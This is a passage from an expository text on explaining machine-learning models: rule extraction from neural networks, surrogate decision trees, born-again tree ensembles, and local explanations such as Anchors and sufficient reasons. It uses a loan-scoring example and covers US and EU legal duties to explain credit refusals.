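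Researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule, yet they extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. This limit also misses any rule that needs more than four conditions. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules that their version of SUBSET could find for each unit, which made the rules less faithful to the network.

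### KBANN and MofN

Craven's three rules are equivalent to one shorter rule, which requires that *x*₁ is true and that at least two of the three conditions "*x*₂ is true", "*x*₃ is true" and "*x*₅ is false" hold. The second requirement is an *m-of-n rule*, which fires when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. A single "5 of 10" rule replaces 252 ordinary rules with five conditions each. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output often contained hidden patterns of this kind, and designed a method called MofN to find them directly.

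They applied it to networks that another of their programs, KBANN, had built from rules written by experts. KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in those rules and puts large weights on the links from its conditions. It also adds links with small weights, so that training can bring in conditions that the experts left out. Engineers then train the network on examples in the usual way, and MofN turns the result back into rules in six steps:

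1. For each unit, group the incoming links with similar weights, and stop when no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average for its group.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit exceeds its threshold, or that makes no difference on any training example.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write one rule for each unit, which compares the weighted number of true conditions with the threshold.
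6. Simplify the rule to remove the weights where possible.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, illustrates the method with a unit that has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. After the first two steps, four weak links have a weight of 1.1 each and three strong links have a weight of 6.1 each. One strong link and all four weak ones total 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold, but two strong links alone total 12.2, which exceeds it. The weak links can never change the outcome, so step 3 removes them, and the final rule requires at least 2 of the 3 strong links to be active.

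Any threshold from 10.5 up to 12.2 would give the same rule. At a threshold of 10, one strong link and all four weak ones together would exceed it, so the rule would have to include the weak links.

When several groups remain, the last step may produce more than one rule. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 10, four links with a weight of 5.1 and three with a weight of 3.5. It exceeds its threshold if two of the four conditions hold, if one of the four and two of the three hold, or if all three hold. If simplification would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum, which is harder to read. MofN is much faster than SUBSET because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links to each unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

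### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start reading a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 bases, half of which were promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. The rules were so strict that they matched none of the promoters, so they classified half the sequences correctly. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where superfluous DNA begins or ends. They used 1,000 sequences of 60 bases, and the textbook rules were right for 61% of them.

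The researchers repeatedly trained KBANN networks on nine-tenths of the sequences and tested them on the rest. On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET or from three methods that did not use a network. On splice junctions, the MofN rules were far more accurate than SUBSET's, but C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees from data and turns them into rules, did just as well without a network.

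SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts wrote, but about as many conditions in total. One of its promoter rules fires when at least two of three particular bases are present and no harmful base occupies any of the three positions. Other promoter rules keep their weights, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the set is "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the network's 3,000 links.

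The rules taken from the literature included a group about the twist of the DNA molecule, but after training, the network no longer used them. A program that revised the original rules without using a network dropped them too, so their removal was probably not a side effect of MofN. This is evidence that bases outside the two main binding sites matter less than those rules suggested.

Both problems may have favoured MofN. An enzyme can bind to a promoter if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is naturally an m-of-n condition. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged this and called for tests on a wider range of data.

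### The errors that rules leave out

Towell and Shavlik also measured how often the rules agreed with the networks on the training examples. Unusually, they reported separate figures for the examples the networks classified correctly and those they misclassified.

| Problem and method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
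| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The figures for MofN on promoters cannot all be exact, since the overall rate should lie between the other two. But in every row, the rules reproduced most of the networks' correct answers and few of their mistakes. Since a sequence can only be classified as a promoter or not, the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a network's wrong answer. An engineer who read the MofN rules to find out why a network misclassified some promoters would be studying a model that made only about a tenth of those mistakes.

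High overall fidelity can hide the rules' failure to reproduce a network's mistakes, because good networks make few of them. The splice-junction figures imply that the networks misclassified only about 3% of the training examples. Even if the rules had disagreed with the networks on all of those, overall fidelity would have fallen by only about one more percentage point. Disagreements between the rules and the networks are also an unreliable way to find the networks' errors. By the same figures, the networks were right and the rules were wrong in more than half of those cases.

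Towell and Shavlik think that MofN corrects some errors because it removes weak links, which often encode chance patterns in the training data. In support, they found that the rules' accuracy fell less from training to test examples than the networks' did. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the promoter networks improved and the rules lost an advantage they had shown in earlier tests. They also tested the networks and MofN on artificial problems with known answers. In all but one of the settings where the network could learn the concept, MofN needed fewer training examples than the network to get every case right.

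Zhou describes a dilemma between fidelity and accuracy. When a network gets a case wrong, the extracted rules can either repeat the error, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *using* networks, which aims for an accurate model that people can read, from rule extraction *for* networks, which aims to show how a particular network works. Rules that are more accurate than the network are useful for the first purpose but flawed for the second. Anyone using rules for debugging should therefore separately measure their fidelity on the network's errors, as Towell and Shavlik did.

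### Two fragile assumptions

SUBSET and MofN both assume that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so that each condition is either true or false. Suppose the three strong links in the seven-link example come from other units, and two of those units output 0.8 while all other inputs are 0. The total is 2 × 0.8 × 6.1 = 9.76, below the threshold of 10.9, but the rule "2 of these 3" still fires if we count both units as "on". Engineers can make outputs more extreme by training with a steeper activation function, but Craven points out that units in ordinary trained networks often use intermediate values. With more than two classes, even the output units may not be near 0 or 1, because the network's answer is the class with the highest output.

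MofN labels each rule with the name from the experts' original rules, so it also assumes that training does not change what a unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that these meanings were usually stable in their networks. They also warned that training may adapt an existing unit to supply a concept that the network needs but the experts left out. In a lending network, for example, a unit labelled "can afford the repayments" might come to depend partly on postcode. The extracted rule would still have the old label, and a reader could easily trust the label without checking the conditions.

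Most networks start from random weights and have no labels to preserve. Several of their hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, often represent one property together, so a rule about a single unit may not mean much. Craven adds that rule sets built unit by unit tend to grow with the size of the network, even when a larger network has learned nothing more complicated. In 1993, he and Shavlik extended MofN to ordinary networks by training them with a penalty that pulls the weights into clusters. But a network trained this way may learn something different from the one people wanted to explain. Both assumptions are even less realistic in deep networks.

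### Proving a rule for the whole network

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, avoided both assumptions in 1995 by testing rules against the network as a whole. His method, *validity interval analysis*, looks for a contradiction:

1. Take a proposed rule, such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is yes".
2. Assume that the inputs lie in those ranges but the answer is no.
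3. Give every unit an interval for its possible outputs, and work forwards and backwards through the network to shrink the intervals as far as the weights allow.
4. If no possible values remain for some unit, the assumption was false and the rule holds for every input that it covers.

In the loan network, the method proves the rule "approve anyone with savings and a high income". With those two inputs set to 1 and postcode anywhere from 0 to 1, the total is between 12 and 16, which contradicts a refusal because a refusal requires a total of 10 or less. The method does not prove the rule "approve anyone with savings", because the total can then be anywhere from 8 to 16, which includes values low enough for a refusal.

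Working backwards makes the method more powerful than Gallant's earlier version, which only worked forwards. Suppose an input *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, two hidden units output *x* and 1 − *x*, and the output unit adds them, so the result is always 1. We want to prove that the result is above 0.5. If we only work forwards, each hidden unit could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the sum anywhere from 0 to 2, so we can't rule out a result of 0.5 or less. If we instead assume that the sum is 0.5 or less and work backwards, neither hidden unit can be above 0.5, so *x* must be exactly 0.5. The sum is then 1, which contradicts the assumption.

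Thrun computed the intervals with linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. Any rule the method confirms is certain to hold, but the method can fail to confirm a true rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately.

He tried it on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some positions were unsafe because the arm would hit the table. The program started from a random position that no rule covered yet and widened the range of angles for each joint as long as it could prove that the network's answer stayed the same. One rule, which covered 17.1% of all possible positions, was that the arm was safe if the second joint was at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less.

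Such general rules were possible only far from the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. No finite number of rules could cover every position, because the boundary is curved and each rule covers a box-shaped region. The rules were all correct, but 10,000 are too many for a person to read. Thrun suggested that the best description of a complex network may be the network itself.

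### How hard the problem is

Better programming is unlikely to fully solve these problems. According to Zhou, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network is *NP-hard*, as is learning them directly from data. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Even checking an extracted rule is hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considered networks of ReLU units, which are common in modern deep networks and output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. He proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is *co-NP-complete*, both for ordinary if-then rules and for m-of-n rules. A single counterexample can quickly show that a rule is false, but no known method can always quickly confirm a true one.

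The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must be true. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any set of inputs satisfies every clause. Wurm builds a network that has a unit for each clause and an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check every such rule would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

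This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that rules for a typical network are hard to check. It is compatible with Thrun's method, which does not confirm every true rule. Wurm also proves that checking whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the answer for every input, is at least as hard. He studies verification because many extraction programs rely on random sampling and approximation, so their rules may be false for some inputs. He writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had worked on this thirty years before.

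### Support vector machines and forests

From about 2002, researchers also extracted rules from support vector machines. Some methods combined the training cases that define the machine's boundary with typical cases from each class, drew boxes around them and turned each box into a rule. Others used the pedagogical approach, training a tree or a rule learner on the machine's outputs. David Martens and colleagues did this for credit scoring in 2007.

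Random forests and boosted trees are easier to convert because every path through a tree is already a rule. The difficulty is the number of rules: 500 trees with 64 leaves each contain 32,000 paths. RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, collects rules from the trees, treats each as a new feature that is 1 when the rule fires, and fits a linear model to them. The lasso, the kind of regression that LIME also uses, gives most rules a weight of zero. For the loan example, two rules are enough to reproduce every score:

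score = 10 + 40 × (high income) + 30 × (high income and savings)

Houtao Deng's inTrees (2014) scores each path by its length, its error rate and how many cases it covers. It removes conditions that make little difference and puts a small selection of the remaining rules in an ordered list, where the first rule that applies gives the answer.

RuleFit fits its weights to the real outcomes, not to the forest's predictions. In Zhou's terms, it extracts rules using a forest, and the result is a new model whose predictions may differ from the forest's. A lender that scored applicants with the forest but explained the scores with RuleFit could give some applicants a reason that had nothing to do with their score.

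## Replacing the whole model by a readable copy

Unlike RuleFit, a *global surrogate* learns from the black box's own outputs, so that people can read the copy in place of the original. Analysts build one in four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, which may be real cases or artificial ones.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output.
3. Train a small decision tree or a short list of rules to predict those outputs.
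4. Measure fidelity on fresh cases that played no part in the training.

This is the pedagogical approach to rule extraction, and it works on any model that people can query. The choice of inputs in the first step matters most because it determines where the copy has to match the model.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, a program that copies a neural network as a decision tree. It uses the network as an *oracle*, which supplies the answer for any input the program submits. An ordinary tree program such as C4.5 has a fixed supply of training cases. Each split divides that supply, so the program often has to choose the lowest tests in the tree from a handful of cases. TREPAN can make up more cases whenever it runs short:

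1. Replace the outcomes in the training data with the network's answers, and start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach that leaf, generate artificial ones that satisfy all the tests above it, and ask the network for their answers.
4. Choose a test for the leaf, which creates two new leaves.
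5. Repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or no leaf needs another test.

To pick a leaf, TREPAN computes

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that end up in the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with only 10% of the cases but a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN's order means that users can stop at any size and still have a tree that covers every case and has dealt with the largest sources of disagreement.

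Each test can be an *m*-of-*n* rule. TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature and then tries adding conditions, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. In the loan example, it could start with "high income", add "substantial savings" and require both, giving a single test that reproduces all of the model's decisions.

The program adds no further test to a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases reaching that leaf. By a formula in Craven's thesis, this requires 52 cases that all get the same answer. The network may therefore still treat up to about one in twenty of the leaf's cases differently.

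### Four networks and their copies

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They limited each tree to 15 tests and measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out cases.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
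|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in the C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in the TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The copies were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant for every problem except promoters. They also had fewer tests, with the largest gap in protein coding, where the copy had 10 and C4.5's tree had 155. But an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a test on one feature. If we count every condition separately, the protein-coding copy has 36 against C4.5's 155, but the promoter copy has 23.8 against 11.2, which makes it harder to read than C4.5's tree.

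A fidelity of 85.7% on promoters means the copy disagreed with the network on one case in seven. Combining fidelity with the error rates also gives the share of the network's mistakes that the copy repeated. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the copy on 12.4%. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Both were therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 ≈ 3.75% of cases, which is about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. These copies did better than the MofN rules, which repeated few of their networks' mistakes, but an engineer could not have used the promoter tree to find out why the network fails.

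Later programs followed the same plan. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), Dancey presented one called ExTree and tested it on 12 public data sets. Its trees also predicted better than trees learned directly from the data.

### Choosing the cases to query

TREPAN's artificial cases are not always realistic, because it draws each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. In the loan example, half the applicants it generates have an income that does not match their postcode. The model must extrapolate for these applicants, and the tree may use some of its limited number of tests on them.

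For example, suppose we add the term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) to the loan formula. The model would now give a loan to any high-income applicant in the poorer district, but there are no such applicants. Drawing the three features independently makes all eight combinations equally likely, and a tree with two single-feature tests can match the model on at most seven of them. One tree that achieves this tests income and then postcode, and does not use savings. Its fidelity is 87.5% on the artificial applicants but only 75% on the real ones.

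In his thesis, Craven tried to reduce this problem by recalculating the frequencies further down the tree, using only the training cases that get there. For example, every real applicant on the high-income branch lives in the richer district, so once the tree has tested income, the program stops inventing high-income applicants in the poorer one. But in his experiments, this made almost no difference to fidelity on any of six problems.

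Craven also compared TREPAN with two simpler versions. One drew artificial cases uniformly, ignoring how often each value occurs, and its trees were clearly less faithful than TREPAN's on three of the six problems. The other used only the training data. It did clearly worse than TREPAN on three problems, about equally well on two, and considerably better on the sixth, diagnosing faults on telephone lines. Many features in the telephone data depend on one another, and Craven concluded that the artificial cases had misled the program. Artificial cases can therefore help when training data are scarce but can do harm when features are strongly related.

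The danger is greatest for outsiders who have no training data. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that predicts which credit-card clients in Taiwan will default. They queried it with 10,000 artificial clients and trained a tree on the answers. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the artificial clients and 25.3% on real ones. The tree first split clients by whether a past payment was larger than 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Almost all the others ended up in a single leaf, which predicted default. Someone with only the artificial clients would have seen the 82.7% and could not have discovered the problem.

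Marton and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no queries. They train many networks on invented data sets, then train another network, the *I-Net*, to turn the weights of any such network into a decision tree. While training the I-Net, they can compare each tree with its network on the data that the network learned from, because they invented that data. On eight real data sets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86%, against 73% for trees made with the best of three methods of drawing artificial cases.

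For the credit-card network, the I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8%, barely better than a constant answer. The tree trained on queries predicted default for all but seven clients and agreed with the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict default for about a quarter of clients. A tree that always predicted "no default" would therefore agree with the network on about 75% of them. The I-Net's tree did have a sensible main test, which was whether the previous month's payment was at least three months late.

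### The postcode copy

A copy can have perfect fidelity on real cases and still use different features from the model. The table compares four possible copies of the original loan model, first on the four kinds of real applicant and then on all eight combinations of features.

| Copy | Fidelity on real applicants | Fidelity on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if high income and savings | 100% | 100% |
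| Approve if richer district and savings | 100% | 75% |
| Approve if high income | 75% | 75% |
| Refuse everyone | 75% | 75% |

The second copy is wrong about how the model works, but testing it on real applicants could never reveal this, because their incomes and postcodes always match. Either column would split those applicants equally well, so a tree program trained on them might pick whichever came first in the table. A lender whose copy tested postcode might be accused of redlining even though its model ignores addresses. The opposite mistake would be worse, because if the model used postcode and the copy tested income, the lender could publish a harmless-looking rule that agreed with every decision it had ever made.

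The two copies differ only for applicants with savings whose income and postcode do not match. Someone with savings and a high income in the poorer district scores 80 under the original formula and gets a loan, but the postcode copy refuses. TREPAN's unrealistic queries can show which column the model uses, even though they waste some tests on impossible people. When applicants' features are drawn independently, postcode has no connection with the model's decisions, so TREPAN would choose income.

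The difference between the copies could also start to affect real applicants. If high earners began moving into the poorer district, the model would approve those with savings, but the postcode copy would wrongly predict that they would be refused. The lender could not have foreseen these errors from its earlier fidelity figure.

### Copying a forest exactly

An analyst could rule out the postcode copy by requiring a match on every possible input, which is possible in principle for forests. In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang introduced *born-again trees*, single trees that stand in for a whole group of trees. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), they defined the task as finding the tree that best represents a model's predictions for a given probability distribution of the inputs. The best copy can therefore change with the distribution.

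Thibaut Vidal and colleagues removed this dependence in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020). Their algorithm finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. They proved that finding this tree is NP-hard and that its depth never exceeds the sum of the depths of the forest's trees.

A construction that merges the forest into one tree shows why there is such a limit and why exact copies can become huge. A copy of the second tree is attached to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each of the new leaves, and so on. Every path then runs through all the trees, so the final leaf can hold the forest's answer. The depth of the merged tree is the sum of the original depths, but its number of leaves is the product of the original numbers of leaves. Ten trees with five leaves each would give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, leaves.

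Most of those leaves are unnecessary, because many combinations of tests contradict each other or lead to the same answer. Even so, the forests in the 2020 experiments averaged 51.2 leaves across all their trees, while the exact copies with the smallest possible depth averaged 567.0. Many of the copies' splits were in regions that contained no data. Pruning reduced the copies to an average of 32.8 leaves, fewer than the forests had.

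Pruning makes the tree readable, but the tree is no longer guaranteed to match the model on unusual inputs. With the extra term in the loan formula, an exact copy of the scores needs five leaves: one for low incomes, two for high incomes in the richer district and two for high incomes in the poorer one. No real applicant reaches the last two, so pruning would remove them and leave a tree that doesn't use postcode. This tree matches the model for every applicant the lender has seen, but it doesn't show the model's strange behaviour towards high earners in the poorer district.

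Other researchers have tried other ways to make the copies smaller. *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles* (Suknaic, 2021) looks for single trees that only approximate the forest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* proposes a single tree in which each test combines several features, though such tests are harder to read than tests on one feature.

### Size against fidelity

A larger copy can follow the black box more closely, but it is harder to read. Craven recorded fidelity after each new test was added to a tree. When he copied networks that had learned where the stress falls in English words, fidelity rose steadily as the tree grew. For promoters, the version of TREPAN in his thesis raised fidelity from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average number of conditions in a tree rose from 23.8 to 105.5. Marton and colleagues raised the I-Net's average fidelity from 86% to 92% by using *soft*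 trees, which are harder to read because every test is a weighted sum of all the features.

Making the tree larger does not always make it a better copy. Craven copied a network that others had built to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single test agreed with the network on nearly 80% of days about whether the rate would rise or fall, and adding more tests barely improved this. Yet trading on the tree's predictions would have produced almost the same gains and losses as trading on the network's. Craven attributed this to the many network predictions that were close to zero, where small differences switched the answer between "up" and "down" without much effect on profit.

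Craven could check this idea more directly on a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four tests agreed with the network on whether to stop or continue about 90% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements came when the network rated the two choices about equally. He suggested adding a third answer, "either", so that the tree would show which decisions were close.

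A readable copy can describe a model's general policy well and still be unreliable for borderline cases, such as loan applicants just above or below the cut-off, for whom a small error in the copy can change the decision. If a small copy is accurate enough on its own, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead. Cynthia Rudin makes a similar argument for using readable models rather than explaining black boxes.

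### Testing a copy where it matters

An analyst should compare a copy's fidelity with that of a constant answer. In the loan table, "approve if high income" has a fidelity of 75%, but so does refusing everyone. Measuring fidelity separately for approvals and refusals shows how the two rules differ. "Approve if high income" matches all of the model's approvals and two-thirds of its refusals, while refusing everyone matches all of its refusals and none of its approvals.

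The cases for this test should come from the population the copy is meant to describe. If the copy is used for debugging, the most important cases are those the model got wrong. If it is used to answer complaints, the most important are refused applicants and those near the cut-off. An outsider without real data can still ask whether the values in the copy's own tests are plausible. Someone who knew the size of ordinary card payments might have been suspicious of a first test at 373,000.

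To check which features the model uses, an analyst can train a second copy that leaves out one of the features in the first. If the two copies are about equally faithful on real cases, the analyst can then find inputs on which they disagree and run the black box on those. In the loan example, it is enough to test one applicant who has savings and a high income but lives in the poorer district. If the model approves the loan, the copy that uses postcode is wrong, and if it refuses, the copy that uses income is wrong.

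## Giving a reason for one decision to the person affected

Ben wants to know why the lender refused him, and a copy of the whole model would be little use to him. The law in the United States and the European Union entitles him to an answer. The lender can name the facts that settled the decision or the changes that would have reversed it, and researchers have developed methods for finding both.

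### The legal duties in late 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just tell Ben that his score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and requires the reasons to relate to factors that the lender actually scored. A lender that took its reasons from the postcode copy would therefore break the rule, even if the copy matched its decisions closely.

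The commentary doesn't require a particular method of choosing reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Both methods compare the applicant with a reference point, as a Shapley value does. Compared with applicants like Ana, the only kind who pass, Ben loses 55 points through income and 15 through savings. Compared with all applicants, he loses 23.75 and 3.75. Income accounts for the larger loss in both cases, but with more features the order could depend on the reference point.

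The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when an algorithm prevents them from accurately identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) stated that lenders may not tick reasons on the agency's sample forms if those are not the real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but not the act or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons.

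The main European Union ruling on such explanations arose from a phone contract worth ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). She relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

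The firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it used to reach the actual result. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it does not have to hand over the algorithm, and if it claims a trade secret, a court or authority can examine the material in private. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

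This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court interpreted that condition broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an automated credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers cases where a person makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*.

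It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Amendments published in July 2026 kept the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But they delayed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the duties of the companies that build and use them, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. However, it depends on the high-risk category, and the rules defining that category do not apply yet, so in practice people may have to wait. Dziennik.pl's *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia?* (2026), a Polish guide for people whom an algorithm has turned down, suggests using the GDPR and credit law in the meantime.

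Some applicants may wait even longer, because systems already on the market before the new date have a grace period that lasts until someone significantly changes their design, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A private lender that kept an old scoring model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86. The article also does not apply where other EU law provides the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to exclude cases where the GDPR already entitles someone to an explanation. BEUC wants official guidelines that would require explanations detailed enough for people to spot a breach of the law and complain about it.

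### Anchors

None of these laws names a method. One that produces reasons instead of scores is Anchors, which the team behind LIME published in 2018. An *anchor* is a rule that is true of the case and almost guarantees the same decision for other cases:

share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision ≥ τ

The user chooses τ, usually 95%. The program builds the rule step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, and make candidates by adding one condition that is true of the case.
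2. For each candidate, generate altered cases that satisfy it, run the model on them, and estimate how often the decision stays the same.
3. Generate more cases for the candidates whose ranking is still uncertain.
4. Extend the best candidates by another condition until some rule reaches τ with high confidence.
5. Among the rules that do, choose the one with the largest *coverage*, which is the share of all cases that satisfy it.

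For Ana, "high income" leads to approval only half the time, and so does "substantial savings". Together they always lead to approval, so they form her anchor, which covers 25% of applicants. For Ben, "low income" and "no savings" each guarantee a refusal and each cover half of all applicants, so the program could return either as his anchor. Unlike LIME's coefficients, an anchor shows which other people it applies to.

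An anchor also depends on how the program generates the altered cases. If it draws each column separately, the rule "richer district and savings" leads to approval only half the time, so it doesn't qualify as an anchor. If it draws whole rows from the real applicants, the same rule always leads to approval, and Ana may be told that her address helped.

A rule that holds for 95% of cases can still have exceptions. In 2019 Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva used logic software to search for exceptions to anchors for boosted trees, and on most of their data sets they found at least one for the majority of anchors. Anchors are only meant to hold with high probability, so this does not contradict the method's claim, and some of the exceptions may be combinations that no real person has. But a lender would want to be sure there were no exceptions before telling Ben that "anyone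 with your income would have been refused".

### Sufficient reasons

Logic-based methods provide that certainty. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the case's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be removed. The researchers who developed the idea also call it an *abductive explanation*. To find one, a program translates the model into logical constraints and gives them to a *solver*, which either finds an input that satisfies the constraints or proves that there is none:

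1. Start with all of the applicant's values fixed.
2. Release one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver whether any input with the remaining fixed values gets a different decision.
4. If so, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
5. Repeat for every other feature.

Letting Ana's postcode vary cannot change the decision, so it stays free. If her savings could vary, she could score 50 and be refused, so savings must stay fixed. The same is true of income. Her only sufficient reason is a high income together with savings.

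The reason Ben gets depends on whether the program releases income or savings first. If it releases income first, his lack of savings still keeps the score at 50 or below, so income stays free and the reason is "no savings". If it releases savings first, the reason is "low income". Either reason is enough for a refusal. A lender that reported only the first reason found would be telling the truth, but if that reason was low income, Ben might raise his income, apply again and be refused for having no savings.

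The procedure calls the solver once per feature, so the running time depends on how long each call takes. For a single tree, the program only has to check whether the fixed values still allow a path to a leaf with a different answer. With 30 features and 64 leaves, that is at most 1,920 leaf checks, which a computer can do almost instantly.

Forests are harder, because a decision depends on the votes of many trees. In 2021 Yacine Izza and Marques-Silva proved that finding a sufficient reason for a random forest's decision is NP-hard. Even so, their solver usually took seconds or less on forests of the size people commonly use, and it was faster than Anchors in most cases. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that one major family of solvers has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s,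 thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

The guarantee covers every combination of input values, including combinations that cannot occur. Suppose the lender adds the term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) to its formula, which does not affect any real applicant. "No savings" is then no longer a sufficient reason for refusing Ben, because someone with a high income, no savings and an address in the poorer district would score 150. For a refused applicant with a high income, the reason changes from "no savings" to "no savings and an address in the richer district".

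The analyst can prevent this by adding a constraint to the solver that income and postcode always match. But living in the poorer district then implies a low income, so it becomes a sufficient reason for refusing Ben even under the original formula. This is the same choice as the one between interventional and conditional Shapley values, except that Regulation B allows the lender to cite only the column it scored.

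### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations partly as a way for companies to give people useful reasons without opening the black box. They looked for the altered case *x*′ that minimises

λ × [*f*(*x*′) − target]² + Σ |*x*′ₖ − *x*ₖ| / MADₖ

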